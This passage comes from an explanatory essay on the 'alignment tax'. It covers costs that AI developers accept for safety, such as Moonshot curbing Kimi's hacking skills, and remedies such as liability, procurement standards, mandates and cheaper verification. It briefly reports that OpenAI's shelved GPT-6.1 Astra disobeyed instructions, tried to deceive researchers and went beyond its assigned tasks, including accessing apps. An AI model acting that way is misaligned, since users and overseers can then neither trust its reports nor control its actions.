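However, the new plan protects people from fewer harms. A verified firewall can stop the attacks its specification covers, but it can't stop the AI that wrote it from doing harm elsewhere. ARIA found a better place for the restriction partly by giving up, at least for now, on a general way to contain powerful AI.

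### Two costs that developers accepted

Two AI companies accepted a disadvantage for the sake of safety in autumn 2026, although neither used a restricted architecture. The first, the Chinese start-up Moonshot, reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone download and run it.

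*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Security teams need the same skills to test their own systems, so the model also became less useful to some legitimate users. But Moonshot says it still rivals the best American models at coding, which suggests that most customers lost little.

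The safety gain was also modest. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one is much better at hacking despite the missing data. Unlike an expert system, which can't apply a rule that nobody entered, a language model may be able to work out an attack from its general knowledge of programming. Since the weights are public, other people can also train the model on the material that Moonshot left out.

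OpenAI gave up more in September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had disobeyed instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The model was supposed to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

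OpenAI therefore lost some performance, at least temporarily, and whatever it had spent developing the model. The delay seems to have been short. OpenAI had planned the release for October, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Self-interest may explain part of this decision. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or opens their apps without permission, so releasing one would have hurt OpenAI too. The two cases show that companies sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety in a very competitive market, but not how often they do. Outsiders are less likely to hear about the precautions a company considered and rejected than about those it adopted.

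### What could make the tax bearable

According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax and getting people to pay it, for example through persuasion or coordination. Liability, procurement standards and mandates are ways to get people to pay the tax, while cheaper verification reduces it.

**Liability** raises the share of the harm that the buyer bears. In the earlier example, the buyer bore a quarter of it and wanted SPA's rules only if they prevented more than £9.60 of harm per task. If a court made the buyer compensate everyone affected, the threshold would fall to £2.40. Making the agent's developer liable could have a similar effect, because the developer would have to raise the price of the riskier version.

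Liability works best for harms that are easy to trace and small enough for the responsible company to pay for, such as a payment to the wrong account. A company with £50 million that causes £1 billion of damage can pay for only 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less for systems with a reliable guarantee, but insurers also need a way to estimate the risk.

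**Procurement standards** let a large buyer create a market for products that come with proofs. If a power grid operator buys only controllers that come with a proof, a cheaper controller without one can't compete for the contract. Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it. Buyers and regulators therefore need a way to confirm that the proof applies to the actual product. A procurement standard could provide that, although it would protect only the systems bought under it.

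**Mandates** apply the restriction to every company. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant tax unless somebody enforces the same standard on all of them. A mandate doesn't remove the tax, however. If every company had to use SPA's rules, each would still give up £2.40 per task, which would be worthwhile only if the rules prevented more than £2.40 of harm per task, counting harm to everyone.

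A government also can't easily impose its rules on foreign companies or on models that people have already downloaded. And it may choose a bad restriction. A law that required SPA's current rules could prevent companies from replacing them with something that rejects fewer genuine invoices. A safer law would require a result, such as never paying an unconfirmed account, and let developers decide how to achieve it.

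**Easier verification** doesn't require rivals to agree, so it is probably the simplest of these remedies to start with. Proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size, and Ammann hopes AI will change this. That would reduce development cost and delay, but not the time people spend confirming that a specification is right.

It would reduce the performance tax only if the new checks accepted safe actions that the old ones rejected. Suppose a quick way to confirm account numbers let SPA complete half of the tasks that its rules now stop it from completing. Its completion rate would rise from 29% to 41%, and the rules would have to prevent only £1.20 of loss per task.

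### Restrictions that pay for themselves

Some safety restrictions save money, even though the word "tax" implies a cost. Google's engineers, for example, had to undo fewer changes in Rust than in C++. Leike calls such cases negative taxes. In one comparison, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Alignment had made the small model more useful by training it to follow users' instructions. However, Leike notes that this comparison did not account for content restrictions, which might have made the model less useful.

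A guarantee can also open a market that would otherwise be closed. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple looked for applications in which businesses hesitated to use AI at all because it was unreliable. For such a buyer, an unrestricted agent that completes 53% of its tasks is too risky to use. If the alternative is to leave the tasks undone, a restricted agent that completes 29% of them earns £2.90 per attempt, minus its running costs and any remaining losses. The argument is good in principle, but ARIA dropped the phase meant to demonstrate it in power grids and similar systems.

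Restrictions are most likely to pay for themselves when mistakes are frequent and the company that accepts the restriction also pays for the mistakes, as Google does with Android. They are less likely to do so when the mistakes are rare disasters. Suppose a restriction costs a company £1 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a £500 million loss. It prevents an average of £5 million a year in losses, but there is a 90% chance that the disaster would not have happened in the next ten years anyway. In that case, the company will have spent £10 million without preventing any loss, while a rival without the restriction will have saved the money.
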